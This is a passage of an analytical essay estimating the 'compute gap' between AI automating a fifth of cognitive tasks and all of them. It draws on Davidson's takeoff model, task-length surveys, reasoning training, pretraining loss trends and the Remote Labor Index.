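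But even if one ability explained every score perfectly, tasks could require very different amounts of it. Suppose two tasks have difficulties of 1 and 4 on Ho and colleagues' scale. Any model that is better at one will also be better at the other, so a factor analysis would show a single ability behind both. Yet models gain only 0.39 units on this scale for each tenfold increase in compute, so the harder task would need 7.7 orders of magnitude more compute. Correlations between scores are evidence that tasks depend on the same ability, but not that they need about the same amount of it, and the threshold argument requires both. A common factor may also appear simply because the data include old and new models, and the new ones are better at almost everything.

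### Davidson's 100-task example

The other reason to expect a narrow gap is that handing over part of a job to AI can take more effort than it saves. To give a presentation, someone has to research the topic, plan the talk, write it, check it and deliver it. AI that can write the talk from a plan in a particular format saves little time if a person has to produce that plan first.

Davidson illustrates the consequences with a toy model in the *Takeoff speeds report*. There are 100 basic tasks, and each job needs 90 of them. AI learns the tasks one at a time in random order. It is useless in a job until it can do 80 of that job's 90 tasks, and it can fully automate the job once it can do all 90.

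Each job leaves out 10 of the 100 tasks. In the luckiest case, the first 80 tasks AI learns all belong to the job, and AI becomes useful there at 80. In the unluckiest, AI learns the 10 irrelevant tasks early, and becomes useful at 90. Every job therefore starts to benefit somewhere between 80 and 90. Counting the possible combinations shows how the jobs are spread within that range, if all combinations of 90 tasks are equally common:

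| Tasks AI can do | Jobs in which AI is useful | Jobs AI can do completely |
|---|---|---|
| 85 | under 1 percent | none |
| 87 | 12 percent | none |
| 88 | 34 percent | none |
| 89 | 71 percent | none |
| 90 | all | almost none |
| 98 | all | 1 percent |
| 99 | all | 10 percent |
| 100 | all | all |

When AI goes from doing 85 of the 100 tasks to doing 90, it goes from being useful in almost no jobs to being useful in all of them. Full automation is even more abrupt, because nine in ten jobs include the last task AI learns to do, whichever it is, and can't be fully automated until then.

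If a task counts only in jobs where AI is already useful, AI reaches the 20 percent startpoint after learning about 88 of 100 tasks instead of 20. Suppose that going from 20 tasks to 100 takes 4 orders of magnitude more compute, and that each task adds the same number of orders of magnitude. Each task then adds 0.05, so the last 12 add 0.6. The gap falls from 4 orders of magnitude to 0.6 because the startpoint comes later, while full automation takes as much compute as before.

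The reduction is smaller if the last tasks are unusually hard. On the bell curve used earlier, with a standard deviation of 1.5 orders of magnitude, going from 20 to 99 percent of tasks takes 4.8 orders of magnitude more compute, and going from 88 to 99 percent takes 1.7.

The result also depends heavily on the numbers 90 and 80. If each job needed only 10 of the 100 tasks, AI could do about 10 percent of jobs completely after learning 80 tasks and 33 percent after learning 90, so jobs would be automated much more gradually. And if AI became useful in a job once it could do 9 of its 90 tasks, most jobs would start to benefit when it had learned about 10. Real jobs do share a lot, such as reading, talking to people and planning the day, but a nurse and a tax lawyer probably have much less than 80 percent of their work in common, the minimum for any two jobs in the toy model.

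### The one-year limit

The less time employers have to adapt, the more of a job AI must be able to do before it is useful. Over decades, a company can rearrange its work so that a machine does one step and people do the others, which is how partial automation has usually happened. Davidson's definition of "readily perform" allows less than a year for such changes. If a bank would need five years to rebuild its records for AI that handles only a fifth of a loan officer's work, it can't readily use that AI, but it might quickly adopt AI that could work with the records as they are.

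This argument is partly circular. If AI crosses the gap in a few years, companies have no time to reorganise, so partial automation is rarer and the gap is narrower, which makes the crossing faster. If the crossing takes decades, companies can reorganise as they go, and less work is left to automate in the final year. Davidson expected AI to cross even a large gap in under 20 years, so he thought the barriers would matter. He gave them a weight of 4 out of 5, the same as the differences between kinds of task, but concluded only that the gap should be "smaller", without saying by how much. In the forum post, he adds that the shortage of time reduces the difference in difficulty but doesn't remove it, since AI that can do part of a job should still be somewhat easier to build than AI that can do all of it.

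The reviewer in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* objected to treating a delay in adoption as a smaller compute gap. Both shorten the time between AI's first large effects and full automation. But if effective compute grows twice as fast, AI crosses the gap in half the time, while the faster growth doesn't shorten the nine months a company needs to change its procedures.

The distinction matters most if AI improves AI research, which then produces better AI at an accelerating pace. The reviewer pointed out that this acceleration can continue only if the delay between inventing something and using it shrinks towards zero. It can occur in a model with a narrow gap and no delay, but it eventually slows in a model with a wide gap and a fixed delay. The reviewer wanted Davidson either to include the delays explicitly or to explain why they would shrink.

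This objection seems right. AI research is also almost purely mental work, done by organisations that are unusually willing and able to rearrange it, so the reviewer thought it might face fewer of these barriers than most industries. A single narrow gap for the whole economy would miss the possibility that AI could be doing much of the work of AI research while it still appeared to be far below the 20 percent mark for the whole economy.

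### How well partial automation works now

Current evidence suggests that Davidson's example overstates what it takes for AI to be useful, at least for work done in text. The translators in Merali's experiment worked faster with AI without any company having to reorganise first. Workers who can paste a paragraph into a chat window can give AI one part of a job and do the rest themselves.

Other work is harder to split. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) tested language models on thousands of workplace tasks and gave them all the information they needed. They warn that collecting this information in a real workplace may be difficult, expensive or restricted by regulation, which may deter smaller firms in particular. So AI may do well in their survey on tasks that employers can't yet readily give it. They also expect many jobs to change without disappearing,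 as AI does some of the tasks and people do the rest, whereas Davidson's example rules out such partial automation until very late.

Adoption may also differ greatly between occupations. MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy describes a research forecast that AI will transform particular occupations, especially those with simple, standardised components, but change the labour market as a whole more gradually than some estimates imply. In the 100-task example, by contrast, every occupation starts to change at nearly the same time.

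Better AI could also lower the barriers. An assistant that can use the same email, files and meetings as the person it replaces requires far less preparation than one that needs a special format. If learning on the job is one of the missing abilities, gaining it would make AI better at the tasks and reduce the reorganisation required, so the two reasons for a narrow gap would reinforce each other.

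### Crashing waves and rising tides

The survey by Mertens and colleagues at the research group MIT FutureTech is the most direct test of whether many tasks become possible for AI at the same time. The group had 41 language models attempt examples of more than 6,000 tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. People with experience of the work rated the answers from 1 to 9, giving more than 60,000 ratings in total. A rating of 7 or more meant a manager would accept the answer without edits.

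The group wanted to distinguish two patterns. In a crashing wave, success falls steeply as tasks get longer. Each new generation of models nearly always succeeds at tasks of a certain length that the previous generation nearly always failed, while much longer tasks remain out of reach. In a rising tide, task length has little effect on success, and each generation gets somewhat better at everything.

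They found that, at an average success rate of 60 percent, making a task ten times longer lowered the rate by only about 7 percentage points. This slope was a quarter as steep as the one they calculated from Kwa and colleagues' data on software and research tasks. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from about 60 percent in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70 percent in the third quarter of 2025.

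For the compute gap, a rising tide is closer to evidence for many tasks becoming automatable at once than evidence against it. A crashing wave hits only some tasks at a time, and in the words of a researcher quoted by MIT Sloan, "a few people suddenly get knocked over". With a rising tide, AI improves slowly, but if it is about equally capable across tasks, it reaches the level they require at about the same time.

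In the survey, the length of task that models could do at any fixed success rate doubled every 2.7 months. Nearly all the tasks took between 6 minutes and 5 days, a range of 9 or 10 doublings. This suggests that models would reach a given success rate on the longest tasks roughly two years after reaching it on the shortest. At METR's long-run rate of one doubling every 7 months, the gap would be more than five years. If models improve by 1.4 orders of magnitude of effective compute a year, the average pace on Ho and colleagues' scale, a two-year gap is equivalent to about 3 orders of magnitude.

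That figure covers only differences in length, and the averages may hide larger differences between tasks. A success rate of 60 percent could mean that AI succeeds at every task 60 percent of the time, or that it always succeeds at 60 percent of the tasks and always fails at the rest. METR's results for GPT-5 showed much of the second pattern, even among tasks of similar length. A smooth rise in average performance can therefore consist of thousands of small, sudden changes at different times, and the compute gap depends on how far apart those changes are.

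Success also varied less between occupations than one might expect, from 50 percent for legal work to 69 percent for installation, maintenance and repair (counting only tasks that involve text). Newer models improved by similar amounts in most fields. Shared abilities would produce this pattern. But the group had used GPT-4 to select tasks on which a language model might save at least 10 percent of the time, so it had already removed much of the work that is hardest for AI. Each task also had to fit into a single prompt, and the models had to answer in no more than 700 words. They couldn't open files or exchange messages with colleagues. The tasks hardly required learning on the job or following a long plan, so the survey can't show whether difficulty with either holds AI back.

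One of the group's comparisons suggests a wider gap. Newer models were better than older ones by about the same amount at short and long tasks, but larger models were better than smaller ones mainly at short tasks, with only a modest advantage at long ones. Davidson's gap holds methods fixed, so it is closer to the comparison by size than the one by age. If extra size does little for long tasks, those tasks would take much more compute with fixed methods, even though better methods are now improving short and long tasks together. The size comparison is crude, since it only divides models into those above and below 100 billion parameters, but it suggests that tasks may become automatable closer together in time than their training requirements would imply.

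## How reasoning training and inference compute count toward the gap

The gap is measured in effective training compute, but much of AI's progress since late 2024 has had little to do with bigger training runs on text. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3. They had roughly the same pretraining loss, meaning that after their initial training they were about equally good at predicting text, yet their capability scores were 127 and 149. Counting only the initial training would miss almost all of that improvement.

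Much of the difference came from reasoning training, which is reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as math problems. The model makes many attempts at each problem, writing out its steps (a chain of thought) before it answers, and the training makes the kinds of steps that led to right answers more likely. The model learns, for example, to check its work or drop an approach that isn't working. It also learns to use longer chains of thought, so its answers improve when it has more compute to think with.

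### Compute-equivalent gain

Forecasters usually convert such improvements into training compute with the compute-equivalent gain, which Davidson and colleagues described in a 2023 paper on improving AI without expensive retraining. It is how many times more training compute the old methods would need to do as well:

compute-equivalent gain = training compute needed without the improvement ÷ training compute needed with it

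If reasoning training makes a model trained with 1e24 FLOP as good as one trained with 1e26 FLOP without it, the gain is equivalent to 100 times more training compute, or 2 orders of magnitude. Davidson and colleagues estimated that most of the techniques they surveyed, such as better prompts and access to tools, improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some improved it more than a 20-fold increase would.

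GPT-4o and o3 are a good test case because their pretraining was so similar. If Lorica's scores are on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where a tenfold increase in compute is worth about 9 points, the 22-point difference equals 2.4 orders of magnitude, or about 250 times the compute. With the full range of 7 to 11 points, it is anywhere from 100 to 1,400 times. (Epoch AI puts o3 at 147 instead of 149, which makes little difference.)

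That is far more than the tenfold gain in Epoch AI's earlier rough estimate. The two figures don't measure exactly the same thing, because o3 also benefits from longer thinking and any other improvements OpenAI made after pretraining. The conversion also relies on Meta's LLaMA models, and nobody has trained a GPT-4o with 250 times the compute and no reasoning training to see if it matches o3.

In Davidson's framework, most of this gain counts as algorithmic efficiency. The FLOP spent on reinforcement learning are physical training compute, so a forecaster has to subtract their contribution from the gain to avoid counting it twice. If reinforcement learning raised o3's total training compute by half, physical compute would account for 0.2 of the 2.4 orders of magnitude and better methods for the other 2.2.

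### Longer thinking

Inference compute isn't training compute, so it needs a conversion of its own. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI automation would affect the economy, uses both kinds of compute to work out what share of tasks AI can perform. Its formula is

capability = training compute × (inference multiplier)^(1/m)

The inference multiplier is how many times more computation the model uses on a task than it normally would. The number m is how many orders of magnitude of inference compute it takes to replace one order of magnitude of training compute. With 1e30 FLOP of training, 100 times more inference and an m of 2, capability is

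1e30 × 100^(1/2) = 1e31

so the model performs like one with ten times the training. If m were 1, the same extra thinking would be worth 100 times the training, and if m were 4, only about 3 times.

Extra thinking changes the gap only if it helps more at one end than at the other. If AI can use 100 times more inference on every task, and m is 2 for all of them, every training requirement falls by 1 order of magnitude and the gap stays the same. But an employer might pay for 10,000 times more thinking about whether to buy a rival company than about how to answer a routine email. If m is 2, that would lower the training requirement for the hard task by 2 orders of magnitude and leave the easy one unchanged, so a gap of 4 orders of magnitude would shrink to 2.

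The formula can't hold for unlimited increases in inference compute. GPT-2 took about 4e21 FLOP to train, so at an m of 2, the formula implies that a trillion times more inference compute would make it as capable as a model trained with 4e27 FLOP. In practice, it would mostly produce more bad text. Cost also matters because Davidson counts a task only if AI can do it profitably. If AI answers a customer's question for 5 cents, 100 times more thinking would raise that to $5, which may be more than it costs to have a person answer.

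The value of m also need not be the same for every model. METR researchers suggested in December 2026 that models differ in how efficiently they use additional output tokens, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). If so, reasoning training lowers m, and anyone who measured m on older models would underestimate what longer thinking can do for newer ones.

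### A jump or a multiplier

The reviewer of Davidson's draft predicted that chain-of-thought methods would act as a jump rather than a multiplier. A multiplier makes each FLOP more effective by the same factor in every training run, so a tenfold multiplier lowers every task's training requirement by 1 order of magnitude. A jump makes some tasks possible all at once and may do nothing for others, so its compute-equivalent gain differs by task and has no finite value for tasks that the old methods could never have learned.

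Neither description fits what happened very well. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability, and attributed it to reasoning models. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* broke the index down by company and found that OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, with fairly steady growth before and after each change. The suggested explanation is that Anthropic adopted large-scale reasoning training later.

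A single jump or a single multiplier would have raised scores once, after which they would have gone back to rising at the old pace. A lasting change of pace suggests that reasoning training is more like a second kind of compute, which developers can keep increasing and which has its own rate of return. The reviewer may still be right about particular tasks, since an average over dozens of benchmarks could hide many jumps.

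### Gains that depend on scale

Better methods often help large training runs more than small ones. The Transformer's advantage over older designs, for example, grows with scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with made-up numbers for mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the model works on each token. It might be 1.1 times as efficient as a standard model at 1e20 FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 1e25. A developer moving from the smaller run to the larger would then add 5 orders of magnitude of physical compute but 5.6 of effective compute, without inventing anything in between.

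The measured efficiency gain also depends on the scale of the training run. Suppose a company trains its best model with 1e25 FLOP in 2025 and 3e25 in 2026. If the 2025 methods would have needed 1e26 to match the 2026 model, the new methods are 3.3 times as efficient at the 2026 scale. But if the company trained a model with the new methods and 1e25 FLOP, and the old methods needed 2.5e25 to match it, the gain at the 2025 scale would be only 2.5 times. Davidson thinks the difference is small in practice, because companies probably measure their progress every few months. His reason is less reassuring for the gap, which compares later methods with those of 2020 while training runs grow by many orders of magnitude.

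Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured the gains directly, but only in small models. They trained combinations of public model designs and datasets from 2019 to 2025, using up to 1e19 FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data was worth a 12-fold increase in compute, and better model designs were worth a 3.7-fold increase. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they were worth about a 44-fold increase, or 1.6 orders of magnitude in six years. Epoch AI's best guess for algorithmic progress, tenfold a year, would have given six orders of magnitude over the same period.

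Some of the difference is due to reasoning training, which Patel and Han left out. Scale probably explains some of it too, since GPT-4 took about 2 million times as much compute as their largest experiments. They think better model designs helped mainly by making huge training runs possible, because they stopped the runs from becoming unstable or running out of memory. Small experiments can't show this benefit. But they suspect that selecting data carefully matters less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from poor text too.

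### Gains that differ between fields

Reasoning training works best where a computer can check the answers, so its compute-equivalent gain is probably much larger in programming than in management. In the earlier imaginary economy, bookkeeping needs 1e27 FLOP and running a company needs 1e34. Suppose reasoning training cuts the requirement for bookkeeping by 3 orders of magnitude and leaves the one for running a company unchanged. The requirements are then 1e24 and 1e34, and the gap grows from 7 orders of magnitude to 10. If reasoning training instead cut only the requirement for running a company by 3 orders of magnitude, the gap would shrink to 4.

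Davidson's definition keeps the gap at 7 in both cases because it uses 2020 methods throughout. The difference between the cases then appears in how fast the gap is crossed. A forecaster who divides 7 by one average growth rate will get the crossing time wrong if better methods don't help equally with bookkeeping and running a company.

GATE has the same weakness. It acknowledges that effective compute reduces algorithmic progress to a single dimension and misses how improvements vary with scale, and it accepts this to keep the model simple. That seems reasonable for simulating an economy, but it is a bigger problem for estimating the gap, which exists only because tasks differ.

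### The fall in pretraining loss in 2026

Progress in pretraining has also sped up. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed that developers use pretraining loss as a shared measure of progress, and published OpenAI's figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR's Cotra and Denain (2026) found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. Techkoll puts the acceleration at between 4 and 10 times, depending on how the trend is fitted.

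Loss can be converted into effective compute by comparing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Redwood Research estimated that GPT-4 had 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude more effective compute than GPT-3.5, so each order of magnitude lowered loss by 0.05 to 0.08. This implies that before February 2026, OpenAI's pretraining gained 0.3 to 0.4 orders of magnitude of effective compute per year, and that it has gained 2.0 to 2.9 per year since.

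Even the higher figure may be too low. Under standard scaling laws, each further order of magnitude of compute lowers loss by less than the one before, because part of any text is unpredictable, which keeps loss above a certain floor. OpenAI has since reached a loss of about 0.76. If the exchange rate between compute and loss is constant, getting there from GPT-4 took 1.9 to 2.8 orders of magnitude. If the floor is 0.5 (an assumption, since nobody outside OpenAI can estimate it well), it took 2.6 to 3.8.

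Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) relays a worry that the figures may not allow for a change in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens, and notes that the sample of code was small. Newer models also train more on code, so they might improve on this test without improving as much on other text. This may not matter much, because Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, measured the loss of 19 open-weight reasoning models on code, web pages and other text, and got similar results on each type of text.

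The acceleration could also be a one-off. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. According to *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the average rate is more informative than either slope. From GPT-4 to a loss of 0.76, effective compute grew by about 2 to 4 orders of magnitude in roughly three and a half years, or 0.5 to 1.1 a year. Anthropic's figures fit this explanation fairly well. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the acceleration is less clear. METR thinks this may be partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat.

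### What loss leaves out

If pretraining alone determined capability scores, they should have accelerated in 2026 as well. Techkoll reports that neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's shows a break then. METR's tentative explanation is that the scores depend both on how well the base model predicts text and on how well the finished model uses its output tokens, and that the balance between the two has shifted. OpenAI's models improved mainly at using tokens in 2024 and 2025, and their pretraining improved later.

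In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's reply to Pachocki, Kaplan (2026) notes that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards. Large-scale reinforcement learning greatly raised the scores of Anthropic's models on Epoch AI's index but hardly changed their loss.

Ivanov estimated how much of the improvement in AI models doesn't show up in loss. Among open-weight reasoning models with equal loss, newer ones scored higher, by 6.9 index points a year. That is 52 percent (confidence interval 35 to 75 percent) of the 13.3 points a year by which the best open-weight models were improving overall. At 9 points per order of magnitude of effective compute, 6.9 points a year is equivalent to about 0.8 orders of magnitude a year. Ivanov isn't sure the same holds for the leading closed models.

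### A narrow gap or a fast crossing

Suppose AI takes three years to get from a fifth of cognitive tasks to all of them. How wide was the gap? The answer depends on how one converts those three years of progress into effective compute:

| Conversion | Orders of magnitude per year | Gap crossed in three years |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's loss, 2022 to early 2026 | 0.3–0.4 | 0.8–1.2 |
| Epoch AI's index, at 16.6 points a year | 1.8 | 5.5 |
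| OpenAI's loss since February 2026 | 2.0–2.9 | 5.9–8.8 |

The top two rows could describe the same models in the same years. Two forecasters could therefore agree about everything AI could do and when, but disagree about the size of the gap. In 2025, a forecaster who looked only at loss would say that AI had become far more useful with hardly any more effective compute, which suggests a narrow gap. One who used the index would say that effective compute had grown enormously, so the gap could be wide, with AI crossing it quickly.

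Either conversion gives the right crossing time if the forecaster uses it for both the gap and the speed, but mixing them gives the wrong time. Dividing the index-based gap of 5.5 by the loss-based speed of 0.35 a year gives 16 years. Dividing the loss-based gap of 1 by the index-based speed of 1.8 a year gives less than 7 months.

The index suits Davidson's gap better than loss does, because the gap and the index conversion both hold methods fixed. Loss also leaves out reasoning training, which clearly helps AI perform tasks. At 1.8 orders of magnitude a year, AI would cross Davidson's central gap of 4 orders of magnitude in a little over two years, compared with 8 years at his original average speed. This estimate depends on the assumption that LLaMA's rate of improvement holds for models far more capable than any LLaMA.

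Davidson now thinks that AI has less far to go and is moving faster. In *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, November 2026), he wrote that a moderate rise in the index had brought a large rise in the amount of AI research that AI could do. Taken at face value, this suggests that the gap is narrow, at least for AI research. But if effective compute grew faster in 2026 than the index implies, as OpenAI's loss figures might suggest, then that improvement took more effective compute and the gap is wider.

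## Locating the two ends from what AI can do now

The best AI models can do some paid work but not all of it, so the endpoint lies above their effective compute. If they can't yet do a fifth of cognitive tasks, the startpoint lies above it too, and the gap is at most the distance from these models to the endpoint. If they can already do a fifth, the startpoint lies below it, and the gap is at least that distance.

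### The bounds as of 2022

When Davidson wrote the *Takeoff speeds report*, it was fairly clear that AI was far short of a fifth. That gave an upper bound:

gap < log₁₀(endpoint ÷ compute that the startpoint must exceed)

With Davidson's endpoint of 1e36, the bound depends on how far above the models of 2022 the startpoint must have been.

| The startpoint exceeds | Reason | The gap is under (orders of magnitude) |
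|---|---|---|
| 3e24 FLOP | Largest training run as of July 2022 | 11.5 |
| 1e27 FLOP | Davidson's impression of how fast models improve | 9 |
| 3e28 FLOP | Growth in AI's economic value | 7.5 |

The published summary of Davidson's work gives a bound of 7.5 orders of magnitude for the 3e24 run. This is a mistake, because 1e36 is about 11.5 orders of magnitude above 3e24. The 7.5 presumably came from a startpoint of 3e28, which is about 7.5 orders of magnitude below 1e36.

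The figure of 1e27 is a judgement. After reading papers on scaling and trying out GPT-2 and GPT-3, Davidson thought that even 300 times more effective compute than the best models of 2022 wouldn't be enough for AI to do a fifth of tasks.

The 3e28 is extrapolated from the AI of 2022, which Davidson supposed could readily add $500 billion a year to the economy, about 1 percent of what people earn. AI's economic value seemed to be doubling every two years, while the largest training runs grew about tenfold in the same time, so each doubling in value took about 1 order of magnitude of compute. Getting from 1 percent to 20 takes a little over four doublings, or about 4 orders of magnitude, which raises 3e24 to 3e28.

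But $500 billion was generous, since the market valuations Davidson cites were between $10 billion and $100 billion. Starting from $100 billion, it takes 6.6 doublings to reach $10 trillion, which puts the startpoint at about 1e31 and the gap under 4.9. Starting from $10 billion, it takes 10 doublings, and the gap is under about 1.5. This method isn't much use as a bound, because it can give 7.5 or 1.5 depending on one poorly known input. Davidson notes that a lower starting value would raise the startpoint, but that AI's value might grow faster with compute in future, which would lower the startpoint.

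All of these bounds also rely on the endpoint of 1e36. Davidson took the median estimate in Bio Anchors for AI that speeds up economic growth about tenfold, which was 1e35, and added 1 order of magnitude because AI that can do everything is harder to build. If the endpoint is really 1e33, every bound in the table falls by 3. (Davidson would then want an earlier startpoint too, so the two ends aren't independent.)

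### The bounds with today's models

Updating this to late 2026 requires an estimate of the best models' effective compute, in terms of 2020 methods. GPT-4 is a convenient starting point because its physical compute, 2.1e25 FLOP, is fairly well known. If better methods since GPT-3 made each FLOP 10 to 100 times as effective, GPT-4's effective compute was between 2e26 and 2e27 FLOP. Estimates of the growth since then depend heavily on how one measures it.

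| Measure of progress since GPT-4 | Growth (orders of magnitude) | Effective compute of the best models (FLOP) | Distance to 1e36 (orders of magnitude) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | 2–4 | 2e28–2e31 | 4.7–7.7 |
| Growth of 12-fold a year | 4.0 | 2e30–2e31 | 4.7–5.7 |
| Epoch AI's index | 5.1–8.1 | 3e31–3e35 | 0.6–4.6 |

The last column gives upper bounds if AI still can't do a fifth of cognitive tasks, and lower bounds if it can already do more than a fifth. As upper bounds, they are much tighter than the 11.5 of 2022.

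The bottom row covers a very wide range, and its extreme is hard to believe. It would put today's models within a factor of 4 of AI that can do everything, yet in November 2026 the best of them fell short of professionals on most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. At that extreme, either the index used in the bottom row overstates the growth in effective compute or the endpoint lies above 1e36. The loss figures probably understate it, since they leave out reasoning training.

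### The "crunch time" update

A 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, *Takeoff speeds update*, moved the endpoint instead. Its subtitle is "crunch time", meaning the years in which AI goes from a small but significant share of economic tasks to all of them. The calculation has four steps:

1. The best models of late 2024, such as OpenAI's o1, had effective compute of about 1e27 FLOP.
2. Those models could do about 2.5 percent of AI research tasks.
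3. Going from 1 percent of tasks to 100 takes 6 orders of magnitude, of which 2 get AI to 20 percent and 4 get it the rest of the way.
4. The endpoint is therefore about 2e32.

The post doesn't show how the 2.5 percent enters the calculation, but it is easy to reconstruct. Going from 1 percent to 20 percent takes 4.3 doublings. If the 2 orders of magnitude are split equally among them, each doubling takes 0.46. AI at 2.5 percent is 1.3 doublings past 1 percent, so it has covered 0.6 of the 6 orders of magnitude and has 5.4 left. That gives an endpoint of 2.5e32, close to the post's figure.

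This is nearly 4 orders of magnitude below Davidson's 1e36. The difference may be a little smaller, because the post's figure assumes 2022 methods and the figure in the *Takeoff speeds report* assumes 2020 methods. If methods improved threefold a year, 2e32 FLOP with 2022 methods is equivalent to about 2e33 with 2020 methods. About half of the range in the bottom row of the last table is above even 2e33, so a forecaster can't safely combine the post's endpoint with the index's estimate of current compute.

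Using the lower endpoint moves the model's date for full automation from 2040 to 2032. If effective compute also grows 12-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold, the date moves to late 2028.

None of this is evidence about the width of the gap, because the post takes the 4 orders of magnitude between 20 percent and 100 percent unchanged from Davidson. The only new information is a single point, 2.5 percent at 1e27, which can locate the curve but can't show how steep it is. For example, according to the post, the true share in 2024 might have been 0.25 percent or 15 percent. By the same arithmetic, 0.25 percent puts the endpoint at about 8e33 and 15 percent puts it at about 1.5e31. The endpoint moves by 2.7 orders of magnitude, but the gap stays at 4 because the calculation assumes it.

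The 2.5 percent is also hard to check, as the post says. One piece of evidence is METR's RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks on which the best models of late 2024 did about as well as human researchers working for four hours. Another check is what AI would be worth to a researcher. If it could do 1 percent of the work of someone on $500,000 a year, it would be worth about $400 a month, and at 2.5 percent, about $1,000. This seems plausible for late 2024, but so does half or twice as much.

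The post also uses the share of AI research tasks that AI can do to locate the endpoint for all economic tasks, but Davidson's model treats research as easier to automate. In that model, by the time AI can do 20 percent of research tasks, it can do only 6 percent of all economic tasks. If AI could do 2.5 percent of research tasks in 2024, it could probably do a smaller share of all economic tasks, and the endpoint would be higher.

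The post also includes an aggressive and a conservative scenario, which change both the width and the starting share. The table divides each width into the parts below and above 20 percent, using Davidson's proportions. The endpoint for the aggressive scenario comes from the same reconstruction.

| Scenario | Share of AI research tasks in 2024 | Width from 1 to 100 percent | Width from 20 to 100 percent | Endpoint (FLOP) | Full automation |
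|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 10 percent | 4.5 | 3.0 | about 2e30 | end of 2026 |
| Central | 2.5 percent | 6 | 4.0 | 2e32 | 2028 |
| Conservative | 1 percent | 8 | 5.3 | 1e35 | 2036 |

The post uses two widths, neither based on a measurement. It uses 8 to represent a longer tail of very hard tasks, and 4.5 to lower the endpoint without claiming that AI could already do an implausibly large share of the work.

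Under the aggressive scenario, if effective compute had grown by 1.8 orders of magnitude a year since late 2024, as Epoch AI's index suggests, the best models would have passed 2e30 during 2026 and could do every task. They can't, so something in the scenario is wrong. Its width may be too small, but its starting share of 10 percent could equally be too high.

### A slope from the Remote Labor Index

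Measuring the distance between the two ends takes at least two points on the same scale. For paid work, the best candidates for those points come from the Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built to measure how often AI can complete a real freelance job from start to finish. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the index has 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth $144,000 in total, or $600 each on average. The projects include architecture, graphic design, animation, audio, data analysis and web applications. AI gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with what a paid professional delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects on which AI's work is at least as good as the professional's.

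*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced the test in October 2025, when the best AI agent scored 2.5 percent, or 6 of the 240 projects. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. (Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, gives 16.1 percent, a difference of less than one project.) In November, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent, or 99 projects, for Claude Fable 5.2.

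Suppose, for the sake of argument, that the automation rate is the share of all cognitive tasks AI can do, and that it rises in a straight line with orders of magnitude of effective compute. The rate rose by 38.8 points in 13 months. Going from 20 percent to 100 is a rise of 80 points, so

gap = (80 ÷ 38.8) × growth in effective compute over those 13 months

If effective compute grew 12-fold a year, it grew by 1.2 orders of magnitude over the period, and the gap is 2.4 orders of magnitude. If it grew by 3 orders of magnitude over the period, the gap is about 6. The index's average pace of 1.8 orders of magnitude a year gives a gap of 4.0, which matches Davidson's central estimate, but the match is a coincidence, given how much the answer changes with the inputs.

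The July result fits the straight line poorly. The rate rose by about 1.5 points a month from October to July and about 6.4 points a month from July to November. Unless effective compute suddenly grew four times as fast, the curve was getting steeper.

An S-curve like the one for benchmark scores fits better. It becomes a straight line if we plot the logarithm of the odds of success instead of the success rate, and on that scale the monthly pace after July was only about 1.5 times the pace before. The table compares the two shapes. Its last two columns stop at 90 and 99 percent because an S-curve never reaches 100.

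| Growth in effective compute between the two results | Straight line, 20 to 100 percent | S-curve, 20 to 90 percent | S-curve, 20 to 99 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| 2.0 | 4.0 | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| 3.0 | 6.2 | 3.2 | 5.4 |

All compute figures are in orders of magnitude. On the S-curve, going from 20 to 90 percent takes only slightly more compute than going from 2.5 to 41.3 percent, which AI did in about a year. Because the 2.5 percent is based on only 6 successes, the true starting rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 5 percent, which changes the S-curve figures by roughly a quarter in either direction.

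The same two results can test the widths in the crunch time scenarios. If the curve is straight above 20 percent, going from 2.5 percent to 41.3 percent should take about 2.5 orders of magnitude of effective compute in the central scenario, 1.8 in the aggressive one and 3.3 in the conservative one. Effective compute grew by between 1.2 and 3 orders of magnitude, so the results fit the aggressive and central widths about equally well and the conservative width a little worse. They can't distinguish the widths more sharply while estimates of compute growth vary this much.

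### Why the slope may mislead

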